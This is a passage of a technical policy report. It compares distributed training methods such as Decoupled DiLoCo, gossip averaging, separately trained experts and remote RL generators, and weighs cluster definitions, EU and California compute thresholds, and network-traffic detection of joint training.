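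The method divides the accelerators into groups called learners. Each learner holds one replica and trains it with AdamW on its own share of the data. A central synchronizer, or syncer, keeps the shared weights and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors without accelerators. The researchers split the model into 24 fragments and update each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. An update proceeds as follows:

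1. After each local step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the minimum quorum, and most of the experiments set it to 1.
3. If time allows, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can join. This extra time is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, computes a weighted combination of their changes and takes an outer step, much as in DiLoCo.
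5. It sends the new fragment to all active learners. Each learner overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives, without having stopped training in the meantime.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be idle. The whole exchange is allowed to take two training steps. With 5-second steps, a quorum after 1 second and a 3-second transfer, the exchange has 2 × 5 − (1 + 3) = 6 seconds to spare, and the syncer can spend some of them waiting.

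The weighting corrects for learners that have done different amounts of work. A learner's weight is

tokens × (tokens / steps),

where both numbers count from its last update to that fragment. The second factor is the average batch size, which favours learners whose steps used more text. Here is how three learners would compare, in millions of tokens:

| Learner | Steps | Tokens | Weight | Share of the update |
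|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 | 24 | 24 | 57% |
| Half speed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 29% |
| Full speed, but half its chips have failed | 24 | 12 | 6 | 14% |

A learner that has dropped out gets a weight of zero, and the others keep training. If it returns after a long absence, it copies the current weights and optimizer values from another learner and catches up on the updates it missed during the transfer.

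These learners are training jointly, but except during recovery they exchange data only through the syncer. A test for links between accelerators therefore has to follow connections that pass through machines without accelerators. The phrase "transitively connected" in the US definitions would cover this arrangement if the links were fast enough.

### Bandwidth, failures and accuracy

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the method needs 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centres, compared with 198 Gbit/s for synchronous data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps and accelerators that compute 95% of the time. The lower one also assumes 4-bit updates. The full results of the simulation show how much these assumptions matter:

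| Gbit/s needed for 95% utilization, eight data centres | 1-second steps | 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16-bit gradients | 198 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.84 | 0.17 |

At equal precision, the saving is about 60-fold, and the 4-bit format accounts for the rest. None of the Decoupled DiLoCo figures is close to any threshold discussed so far. Under SB 1047, the synchronous run would count as one cluster if each step took 1 second, but as separate clusters if each took 5 seconds.

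The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model for real, with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The connections between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing links between data centres. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one place and more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison with synchronous training somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large synchronous run would have reserved more bandwidth. The more important finding for a coupling criterion is that spreading the learners across regions barely slowed training at 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

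To study failures, the researchers simulated far more chips than they had. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Goodput is the share of the available computing time that goes into useful training steps:

| Simulated chips | Average time between failures | Synchronous | Synchronous, elastic | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
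| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

When a chip fails, an elastic system pauses to reorganize, then continues without the group of chips that contains it. Douillard's headline comparison of 88% with 27% uses the version without elasticity. The elastic version is a fairer baseline, and it reaches 58% at 1.2 million chips, compared with 88% for Douillard's method. The researchers also deliberately set the assumed one-year failure rate high.

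Even so, the results suggest that developers may adopt this kind of training for reliability, including inside a single building with an excellent network. Traffic between groups of chips could then fall far below what the links can carry. The groups would still count as one under a test based on link capacity, but might count as separate under a test based on traffic.

Douillard reports similar average benchmark accuracy for Decoupled DiLoCo (64.1%) and conventional training (64.4%). The 0.3-point gap is probably noise, since three synchronous 5-billion-parameter runs that differed only in their simulated failures had vision averages ranging from 58.5% to 59.4%. After identical further training, a Decoupled DiLoCo model did better than its synchronous counterpart on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) and worse on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%). All these models are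 small by 2026 standards.

### Gossip and approximate agreement

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer holds one authoritative copy of the weights. Gossip methods do not need one. Each replica averages its weights with those of only a few others, often a single random partner, and the partners change from round to round.

Suppose four replicas hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for some weight. If the first two average their values and the last two do the same, the values become 2, 2, 10 and 10, which are closer together but still differ. One round removes two-thirds of the squared distance from the mean, averaged over all possible pairings. Local training then pushes the replicas apart again, so in practice their values never match exactly.

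Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, divide synchronization into two parts. In the background, the replicas average their weights from the previous round while they continue training. At the end of a round, they may also stop briefly to exchange their newest changes with one partner. The researchers compared several combinations on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas and 100 steps per round. The table gives the perplexity:

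| Method | After 10 billion tokens | After 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 17.53 | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo | 18.65 | 15.52 |
| Background average of all replicas, plus exchange with one partner | 18.80 | 15.60 |
| Random partners for both parts | 19.37 | 15.83 |
| Background average of all replicas only | 19.42 | 15.91 |

The best of the new combinations came within 1% of DiLoCo. Using random partners for both parts worked less well as the number of replicas grew. With 16 replicas and the same total batch size, it gave a perplexity 11% higher than DiLoCo's.

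If eight replicas are paired at random each round, the sites of any two replicas have a one in seven chance of being paired. With 100 steps per round, they exchange data directly every 700 steps on average. They are more closely coupled than this suggests, because updates also travel through other replicas and can reach all eight within three rounds. A test based on how often sites communicate would therefore have to consider the whole group, just as "transitively" connected by cable includes indirect connections.

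The interval is also a poor measure of how far the replicas drift apart. For a simplified version of the method, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between two replicas is at most

2 × η² × σ² × H × F,

where η is the learning rate, σ² measures the noise in the gradients and F depends on the kind of averaging. F is 1 for DiLoCo and 2 for background averaging alone, so dropping the exchange at the end of the round loosens the bound as much as doubling the interval. The measured effect was larger. With background averaging alone at 100 steps, the replicas drifted about as far apart as DiLoCo's did at 500. A rule that looked only at the interval would treat those two runs very differently.

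### Synchronization frequency as a criterion

A regulator could count two sites as one cluster if they combine their updates at least once in some maximum interval. Whether they have done so is already hard to determine in Decoupled DiLoCo, because each fragment has its own schedule, as in Streaming DiLoCo, and a slow or absent learner may miss an update.

More frequent updates don't necessarily mean closer coupling either. The researchers combined two generations of TPU in one run, with the slowest learners trailing the fastest by 18%, and added a further 10% variation in speed. They then tried three settings:

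| Minimum quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Vision benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | None | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| 1 of 8 | None | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| 1 of 8 | Yes | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer updated the shared weights much more often, usually with the work of a single learner, and this produced the worst model. Waiting for more learners made updates less frequent and the model better, so a test based on update frequency would rank these runs in the wrong order.

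Membership can also change with the time of day. In another experiment, four learners trained throughout, and up to twelve more joined intermittently to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. For the same total computation, the run with all twelve extra learners took 62% as long as the run with only the original four. An inspector applying a limit on computing speed might count 4 learners or 16 in this run, depending on the hour. Counting every site that contributed during the past month, for example, would give a stable answer. The records needed for this may exist, because the syncer can log which learners took part in each update so that researchers can replay a run exactly.

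The rule would also need a unit. Seconds are the easiest for an outsider to measure, but the number of seconds between synchronizations depends on the hardware. INTELLECT-1 and the running example at H = 100 both synchronize every 100 steps. Those 100 steps take 38 minutes on INTELLECT-1's small machines and just over 8 minutes in the running example, so a 10-minute limit would include only the running example.

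Counting steps fits the mathematics more closely, since H appears directly in the bounds on how far replicas drift. But an inspector can't count steps without access to the developer's software or logs. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the rule would also have to specify which learner's steps count, because a fast learner takes more steps than a slow one between the same two updates.

Counting the tokens processed between exchanges would avoid that ambiguity, but by that measure Epoch AI's 23 sites synchronize less often than the DiLoCo run in the running example, even though they train in full lockstep. Epoch AI's sites process 1.1 billion tokens between exchanges, while the running example, with 10 million tokens per step and H = 100, processes 1 billion.

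Seconds seem the least bad unit for a rule that outsiders must check, as long as the limit is generous enough that hardware differences don't determine the result.

### Is there a natural maximum interval?

If joint training stopped working beyond some interval between synchronisations, that could justify setting a maximum interval, but the evidence is mixed. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that DiLoCo's perplexity on a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 18.65 at 100 steps to 22.67 at 500 and 28.17 at 1,000. In the original DiLoCo experiments, perplexity rose by only 2.9% when the interval increased from 50 steps to 1,000. Findings on scale also conflict. The 2025 scaling-law study found that larger models tolerate long intervals better, while Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that 1,000 steps did little harm to a 160-million-parameter model and noticeable harm to models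 of 600 million and 1.5 billion.

The length of the runs may explain part of the difference. At about 520,000 tokens per step, 10 billion tokens last about 19,000 steps, so replicas that synchronized every 1,000 steps did so 19 times, compared with 128 times in the main DiLoCo experiment. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also used the same learning rates for every synchronization interval, whereas the scaling-law study tuned them.

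If run length is the main reason, it makes little sense to limit the interval to a fixed number of steps. Stich's result for convex problems allows the interval to grow with the square root of the number of steps in the run. Epoch AI's run has 1.8 million steps, about 94 times as many as this experiment, so by that rule it could use intervals nearly ten times as long. This is only a rough guide for language models, but it suggests that the largest runs might be able to use the longest intervals.

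Another possible limit is the point where one site alone would do as well as joint training. The original DiLoCo experiments didn't reach it. At 1,000 steps, eight workers had a perplexity of about 15.5 at worst, compared with 16.23 for one worker.

Any maximum interval would therefore be a policy choice. A limit of one day would include every run described so far, since the longest interval among them is OpenDiLoCo's 67 minutes. At 5 seconds per step, a day is more than 17,000 steps, far more than these experiments tested. But with so long a limit, nightly backups between data centres could be mistaken for synchronization, so an inspector would also need to know whether the receiving site continues training from what it receives.

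## Separately trained experts and distributed reinforcement learning: is shared model state the better test?

A shared-state criterion ignores networks and counts two sites as one training unit if updates computed at one enter weights that the other goes on to train. It correctly groups sites doing data-parallel training at any link speed. It works less well when developers train parts of a model separately and join them at the end, or when most of the accelerators only generate training data for a model that a few others update. The European Union and California instead count the computation used for each model, which does not require deciding which accelerators form a cluster.

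### What the criterion covers

Synchronous training and DiLoCo are both joint training under this criterion, because each site's updates enter weights that the other site trains next. The updates can take any route, so Covenant-72B, which exchanges them through cloud storage, and Decoupled DiLoCo, which exchanges them through a central program, also count as joint training. Two unrelated tenants of one building count as separate, however fast the network between them is.

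Taken literally, the criterion misses pipeline parallelism, because each site updates only its own layers. It should also count gradients that one site receives from another and uses to compute its updates. With that addition, it covers runs such as Orion-100B.

A workable rule has to require that updates flow both ways within some fixed period, directly or through other sites. Otherwise, the developer of a public model would form a single training unit with everyone who ever fine-tuned it, because the fine-tuned weights contain the developer's updates. All the data-parallel methods meet this requirement, usually within one round.

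### Experts trained apart

An expert is a model, or part of a model, that specializes in one kind of data. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained experts without any communication between them. They first trained a seed model on mixed text, then made eight copies and trained each on a different type of text, such as US court opinions. They then ran the experts side by side and averaged their predictions, giving more weight to experts that had predicted the preceding text well. For example, if two experts start with equal weight and one assigned the preceding text four times the probability that the other did, their weights become 80% and 20%.

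With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the combined model reached a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for a single synchronous model trained with the same computation. Experts trained on random portions of the text did worse than the single model, at 18.9, so the benefit came from specialization. Because running eight experts takes more computation than running one, Li and colleagues also averaged the experts' weights into one model of normal size, which kept more than half of the gain on the types of text used in training. Averaging worked only because the experts started from the same trained seed. When they started from the same random weights instead, the averaged model's perplexity was in the thousands.

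Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for organizations that want to build a language model together but can't share their data. It produces a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several expert blocks in every layer. The work proceeds as follows:

1. One developer trains a public model. In the experiments it had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for three days.
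2. Each data owner downloads it and adds a second expert, which begins as a copy of the public one. The owner trains the new expert on 50 billion tokens of private data and keeps the rest of the public model frozen.
3. Each owner also trains one row of numbers for the router. The router multiplies this row by the numbers that represent a token, and a high result means that the expert suits the token.
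4. The developer puts all the experts into one model and stacks their rows to form the complete router.

Every expert has learned to work alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the experts compatible with one another although they never met in training. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues compared a version with four experts to several alternatives:

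| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate experts combined by Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo did about as well as joint training with the same computation. Its lead of 1.5 points is small for a test with only 100 samples per subtask. When the owners trained their experts without the frozen public expert, the score was only 38.8.

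Image generation allows even less contact. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many steps, predicting at each step how the image should change. Jiang, Seraj and colleagues (2025), in *Paris*, sorted 11 million images into eight clusters by content and trained one expert on each. The method is based on an equation for the ideal change, u, to a noisy image x at time t:

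u(x, t) = p₁(x, t) × u₁(x, t) + … + p₈(x, t) × u₈(x, t)

Here uₖ is the ideal change if the image belongs to cluster k, and pₖ is the probability that it does. Each expert learns one uₖ from its own cluster, and a separately trained router estimates the probabilities. The experts exchange no gradients, weights or activations.

The quality measure below, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better:

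| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Single model trained on all the images | 29.64 |
| Paris, one expert per step | 30.60 |
| Paris, two experts per step | 22.60 |
| Paris, all eight experts | 47.89 |

With one expert per step, Paris used about as much computation as the single model and did slightly worse. Two experts gave much better images but took roughly twice as much computation to generate them. According to the equation, using all eight should have worked best, but it was by far the worst, so real experts evidently fall well short of the ideal on images outside their own clusters. A larger version of Paris reached an FID of 12.45. Jiang and colleagues estimate an FID of 5.5 to 10.5 for an earlier model of the same type that used 14 times as many images and 16 times as much computing time.

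Two papers extend the approach. In *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026), the experts don't need the same training objective, because a conversion formula makes their predictions compatible after training. In *Paris 2.0*, Rouzbayani, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained three video experts with 11 billion parameters each. Each expert used a third of the data and computation that a single model of the same size received. At low resolution, the three together had half the single model's error on a standard measure of video realism (279 versus 561).

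### Is a common start or a final merge enough?

The three experts in Paris 2.0 all started from FLUX.1-dev, a public image model. Starting from the same model doesn't couple them, since no expert's updates reached another expert. If it were enough, the three would also form one unit with every unrelated project that started from FLUX.1-dev.

Joining the experts at the end doesn't couple the sites either, as long as nobody trains the combined model further. This is sensible for a rule about clusters, because the accelerators never had to work at the same time. Li and colleagues note that experts can train one after another on the same GPUs. Their separate training never needed more than two eight-GPU machines at once, while their largest synchronous model needed 16 such machines.

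The same answer is wrong for a rule meant to limit how much computation goes into one model. FlexOlmo's results suggest that training experts separately can use computation about as efficiently as training them jointly. However, all of these models are small, and the FlexOlmo experts relied on a public model that had already trained on 20 times as many tokens as any one expert added. That public model was trained in an ordinary synchronous run on 512 H100s, which the shared-state criterion would cover.

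Further training after the merge complicates the shared-state test. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines separately trained models into one mixture-of-experts model and then fine-tunes the whole model. The fine-tuning site trains weights that contain every site's updates, but it sends nothing back to the other sites. FlexOlmo has a similar optional step that adjusts only the router.

In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained 64 experts in four batches. Each expert after the first batch started from a weighted average of earlier experts. If the same sites took part in several batches, each would end up training weights that contained the others' updates, and they would count as one unit. This would closely resemble local SGD with a very long interval between averaging steps. Under the shared-state criterion, sites that average their weights only once, at the end, are separate. Averaging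 once earlier and then continuing to train would make them one unit, so a single exchange can change the classification of a run that has lasted months.

### Reinforcement learning with remote generators

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes only forward passes, and many machines can do it independently.

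Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two weeks of experiments in which Prime Intellect divided the work this way. They started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In each round:

1. A central cluster sent its latest weights, 62 GB in all, to volunteers' machines through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
2. The machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and coding problems. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, with a penalty for missing a requested length.
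3. Validators checked that the machines had used the right model.
4. The central cluster used the 4,096 answers to make eight updates to the weights, which took about 22 minutes.

These stages overlapped, so the volunteers' machines always worked with weights at least two rounds old. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm.

The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition (78.8% against 76.6%) and on coding (67.8% against 66.1%), but lower on following instructions (81.5% against 83.4%). Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmarks on which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but they consider it unclear whether decentralised training was the cause.

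The volunteers' machines received weights but never changed them, so under the shared-state criterion only the central cluster was training. The machines that generated answers performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the cluster, so the criterion would leave out 82% of the run's computation. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow as models are trained on harder problems, because more attempts will fail and contribute nothing to training.

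The two groups still depended on each other in every round. The central cluster needed new answers to continue, and the generators needed recent weights because the cluster usually rejected answers generated with outdated ones. At 10,000 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token, the text of all 4,096 answers takes up only about 160 MB, while every machine had to download 62 GB.

A broader criterion could treat two sites as coupled if each repeatedly uses what the other produces, whether weights, gradients or training data. This would include INTELLECT-2's generators, but it might also include too much. For example, a company might update its chatbot every month and train each new version on customers' conversations. The servers that run the chatbot would receive weights and return training data, so all of them would count as part of the training cluster. The rule could avoid this by including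 only accelerators used mainly to produce training data, but an inspector would then need to know what happened to their output.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". If the teacher has already finished training, the dependence is one-way, because the teacher's site uses nothing that the student's site produces. The same is true of synthetic data (training material written by a model) if the developer generates all of it in advance. The sites would not be coupled under either criterion, even if the student gets most of its abilities from the teacher.

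RL with a single round is almost the same thing, since one model generates a fixed set of answers and another trains on the best of them. Each further round with new weights makes the dependence more clearly mutual. But a rule that counted one-way dependence on data would have no natural limit, because developers train on internet text, much of which now comes from AI models.

The table compares the two criteria:

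| Case | Shared state, updates both ways | Feedback loop of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, DiLoCo, asynchronous variants | Joined | Joined |
| Layers split between sites | Joined, if gradients for activations count | Joined |
| Fine-tuning a public model | Separate | Separate |
| Experts joined only at the end | Separate | Separate |
| Experts repeatedly merged and retrained at the same sites | Joined | Joined |
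| RL with remote generators | Separate | Joined |
| Distillation from a finished teacher | Separate | Separate |

### Counting computation per model

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model and protect it against theft, among other duties. The threshold applies regardless of where the accelerators are or how fast their links are, so the work of all Covenant-72B's peers would count towards one total.

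The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include. As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or averages | Yes |
| Training a model whose weights serve as the starting point | Yes |
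| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers in RL | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

Suppose a developer trains a seed model with 10^24 operations, then gives copies to eight sites, each of which trains its copy with another 1.5 × 10^24. If the developer then averages the eight models, the total is 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold even though no site came close to it. The shared-state criterion misses this case. The rule on combined weights is less clear about a model like Paris, where a router chooses between complete networks and nobody combines their weights. The general rule would probably cover it if the developer offers the whole collection as one model.

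These rules in the guidelines do not treat RL separately, but answers generated for training fit the guidelines' description of synthetic data. If a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to pretrain and its RL updates took 0.5 × 10^24, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24. Generating the answers at INTELLECT-2's ratio would add 2.25 × 10^24 and bring the total to 1.075 × 10^25, just above the threshold. But estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider acting in good faith could report a total above or below the threshold.

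The exception for distillation is the largest gap. If a student is trained with 10^24 operations on a teacher's private outputs, its total must include the computation that generated those outputs, but not the teacher's own training, which may have taken 100 times as much. The result is similar under both coupling criteria, which treat a finished teacher and its student as separate.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organization that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Each FlexOlmo expert used 5% as many tokens as the public model, so a single data owner would be far below that limit. The seven experts together used 35%, so whoever combined them might exceed it. FlexOlmo itself is below the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23 operations, but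 the rule could matter for a larger version. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

California also counts computation per model. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. The definition leaves open whether generating the answers used in RL counts, and it has no specific rule for merged models or synthetic data. A court could treat eight merged experts as one model with a combined total or as eight models with separate totals.

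Counting per model suits laws about what developers release, and it handles merged experts better than any of the coupling criteria. But it can't replace a cluster definition in a rule that limits hardware. A data centre that is idle, or trains hundreds of small models, may have enormous capacity even though no single model is near a threshold.

### What an outsider would need to see

Both approaches depend on records that developers hold. In the EU, providers estimate their totals by any method they choose and must document their assumptions. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can request documentation of the training process, computing resources and energy consumption. To check a merged model's total, the office would also need to know which earlier models went into it.

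Two models' weights sometimes show that they started from the same model. FlexOlmo's data owners all kept the public model's attention layers frozen, so anyone with two of their models could confirm the common origin by checking that those layers are identical. Ordinary training changes every layer, so the evidence is then statistical at best.

An inspector could compare hashes to check whether two sites share a model during training. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one number in the file changes the whole code. In INTELLECT-2, every volunteer's machine computed a hash of the weights it had downloaded and compared it with the central cluster's. If two sites log the same new hash at the start of every round, they are almost certainly using the same model. But INTELLECT-2's generators would pass this test even though they do no training. Different hashes are also weak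 evidence that two sites are training separately, because gossip replicas never match exactly, and storing the same weights in another number format changes the hash.

Saved copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, would allow a stronger test. An inspector could take a site's checkpoint from the start of a round, repeat the site's own training on the logged data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than the small rounding differences expected between machines, updates probably came from somewhere else. The inspector would need the developer's weights, data and software, so the check would probably have to take place on the developer's premises.

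INTELLECT-2 also shows that some checks on remote computation need little computation themselves. Its generators recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed them by about 1%. Validators could check these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the generators produced the answers, and could detect a substituted or simplified model. However, the project's organizers owned the model and were checking volunteers, whereas a regulator would be checking the organization that holds the weights and writes the logs. Fingerprints that prove an answer came from a particular model can't rule out contributions from other sites.

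A training run across several large sites would involve many people, and some of the staff may know about sites that the records leave out. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations of the law to the authorities.

Records also have to last until someone asks for them. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, which cover less than two hours at 22 minutes per round. Keeping every 62 GB checkpoint would be expensive, but a hash is only 32 bytes, so a rule could require developers to log a hash for every exchange and keep a small sample of full checkpoints for inspection.

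## Recognising joint training from network traffic

A network operator can measure the traffic between machines without reading its contents or seeing the developer's records. Two cloud companies already use such measurements inside their own data centres to work out which of their GPUs are training together, or how a training job divides its work. No test of the same methods between distant sites appears to have been published. Between sites, DiLoCo can produce the same average traffic as a routine backup, so an observer also has to consider the direction, size and timing of transfers.

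### What traffic shows without its content

A flow record summarizes one transfer over a network. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a training platform where each record typically contains the transfer's start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches involved. Together, these records show which machines exchange data, how much, in which direction and in what rhythm.

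Encryption hides the content of a transfer but leaves most of this visible. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes a test on groups of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. A classifier identified the agents' task from their encrypted traffic about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Without information about sizes and volumes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time. The test covered models in use rather than in training, but training traffic is probably more regular because the same step repeats many thousands of times.

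The table shows what an observer would measure in the running example of two sites, 100 billion parameters, 5-second steps and 16-bit values. The averages are for each direction in which the data flows:

| Activity | Size of each transfer | Direction | Interval | Average Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 200 GB | Both ways | 5 seconds | 320 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 200 GB | Both ways | 500 seconds | 3.2 |
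| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 36 fragments | 5.6 GB | Both ways | About 14 seconds | 3.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 fragments | 8.3 GB | To and from the syncer | About 5 seconds | 13 |
| Copying the weights to storage | 200 GB | One way | 500 seconds | 3.2 |

Synchronous training has the clearest pattern, with equal bursts of traffic in both directions at every step. The original DiLoCo also produces equal bursts, but they are minutes apart. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic out. On a link of exactly 3.2 Gbit/s, each fragment would take 14 seconds to send, so the traffic would be continuous.

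In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site's traffic with the syncer looks much like regular reading and writing of files on a remote server, with gaps when a slow learner misses an update. With gossip methods, communication partners change over time, so a short record of traffic would show only some of the connections.

An observer also needs more time to recognise training in which the machines exchange data less often. Synchronous training at 5 seconds per step produces 12 exchanges in one minute. At the same step time, DiLoCo with H = 100 exchanges data once every 100 steps, so recording 12 exchanges takes 100 minutes. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised about every 40 minutes, so recording 12 exchanges would have taken about eight hours.

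### Finding jobs inside a data centre

LLMPrism is a tool for finding out why training jobs run slowly. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built it for a platform whose customers do not disclose how they have set up their jobs. It works from flow records as follows:

1. Each GPU starts as its own group. Whenever a record shows a transfer between two GPUs, the tool merges their groups.
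2. The tool merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. This is necessary because tensor-parallel traffic stays within a server and never reaches the network switches.
3. For each pair of GPUs that exchange data, it finds the longer pauses between transfers and uses them to divide the record into training steps.
4. It classifies each pair. Neighbours in a pipeline send transfers of a single size within a step, while data-parallel partners send transfers of several sizes.
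5. It corrects mistakes by transitivity. If A and B are data-parallel partners, and so are B and C, then A and C must be as well.

The first step closely resembles the "transitively connected" test in the US cluster definitions, except that the lines between machines represent actual transfers instead of link capacity. This step would correctly separate the jobs of the drug company and the film studio that share a building.

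LLMPrism identified 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the users. They also tested it on five 1,024-GPU jobs whose true configuration they knew. It classified every pair correctly from one minute of records, compared with 96% without the correction in step 5. The tool also reconstructed the timing of the training steps in another 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3%.

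These results depend on a feature of Jiang and colleagues' platform, where only GPUs in the same job exchange data. This let them merge any two GPUs that did so. Between sites, the same rule would merge two unrelated clusters after a single file transfer. Step 2 could also go wrong, because two jobs that shared all the same servers would look like one.

Alibaba Cloud instead uses how traffic rises and falls over time. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) describes a system that monitors more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 training jobs at a time. The company already knows which machines are rented for each job, so the system only has to infer how the work is divided among them. It measures the throughput of every network card once a second, converts the measurements into frequencies and groups cards with similar patterns.

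The grouping works because cards that handle the same part of the model in different replicas send bursts of traffic in the same cycle. If a job's 512 cards fall into 64 groups of eight, the job probably has eight replicas of 64 cards each. Within a replica, later pipeline stages send their bursts slightly after earlier ones, so the timing shows the order of the stages.

SkeletonHunter's published accuracy figures measure how well it detects network failures, not how often its groups were right. The system uses the inferred pattern to decide which connections to test for faults. Over six months, 98.2% of the network failures it reported were real, and it found 99.3% of those that occurred. Liu and colleagues warn that the grouping may fail when customers are debugging or use unfamiliar kinds of parallelism, and DiLoCo may well count as unfamiliar.

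Their data also shows how much the averaging period matters. In one example, the true peaks were close to the network card's full speed, but the measured peaks reached only about 15 Gbit/s because the bursts were much shorter than the one-second measuring interval. The cards in the cluster they evaluated run at 200 or 400 Gbit/s.

Both companies were monitoring their own networks, and their customers had no particular reason to mislead them. Someone who wanted to mislead a monitor could alter their traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using power, network and chip measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. It adds that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that they become less accurate when training is spread over several cloud providers.

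*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since described tests of this kind on servers with eight GPUs. It concludes that training on several GPUs is harder to disguise than training on one, partly because the traffic between the GPUs gives the classifier more data to use. But these classifiers only detect whether machines are training, so they could correctly identify training at two sites even if the two runs were unrelated.

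### A backup that looks like DiLoCo

Suppose site A trains a model alone and copies the weights to storage at site B after every 100 steps. It sends a 200 GB copy every 500 seconds, an average of 3.2 Gbit/s. DiLoCo at H = 100 sends the same amount at the same interval. An observer who measured only the traffic leaving site A, however precisely, could not distinguish these copies from joint training.

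The direction of traffic is the easiest way to distinguish joint training from backups. In DiLoCo, site B sends 200 GB back to site A in every round, whereas a site receiving a backup sends only brief acknowledgements. This test fails if site B is training its own model and storing its backups at site A, because large transfers then go both ways. That is a sensible arrangement for a company with two data centres.

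The sizes of the transfers may help distinguish joint training from backups of separate training runs. Two DiLoCo sites train the same model, so if they use the same number format, they send equal amounts of data in every round. Two unrelated models are seldom exactly the same size. A backup is also usually larger than the weights alone, because resuming a run properly requires AdamW's two running averages for each weight. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at 2 bytes per value, the backup is 600 GB and the weights alone are 200 GB. But a company might train two versions of one model at its two sites and back up only the weights, so the backups would be the same size. The size of a DiLoCo update also depends on its format, and at 4 bits per value the update for this model is only 50 GB.

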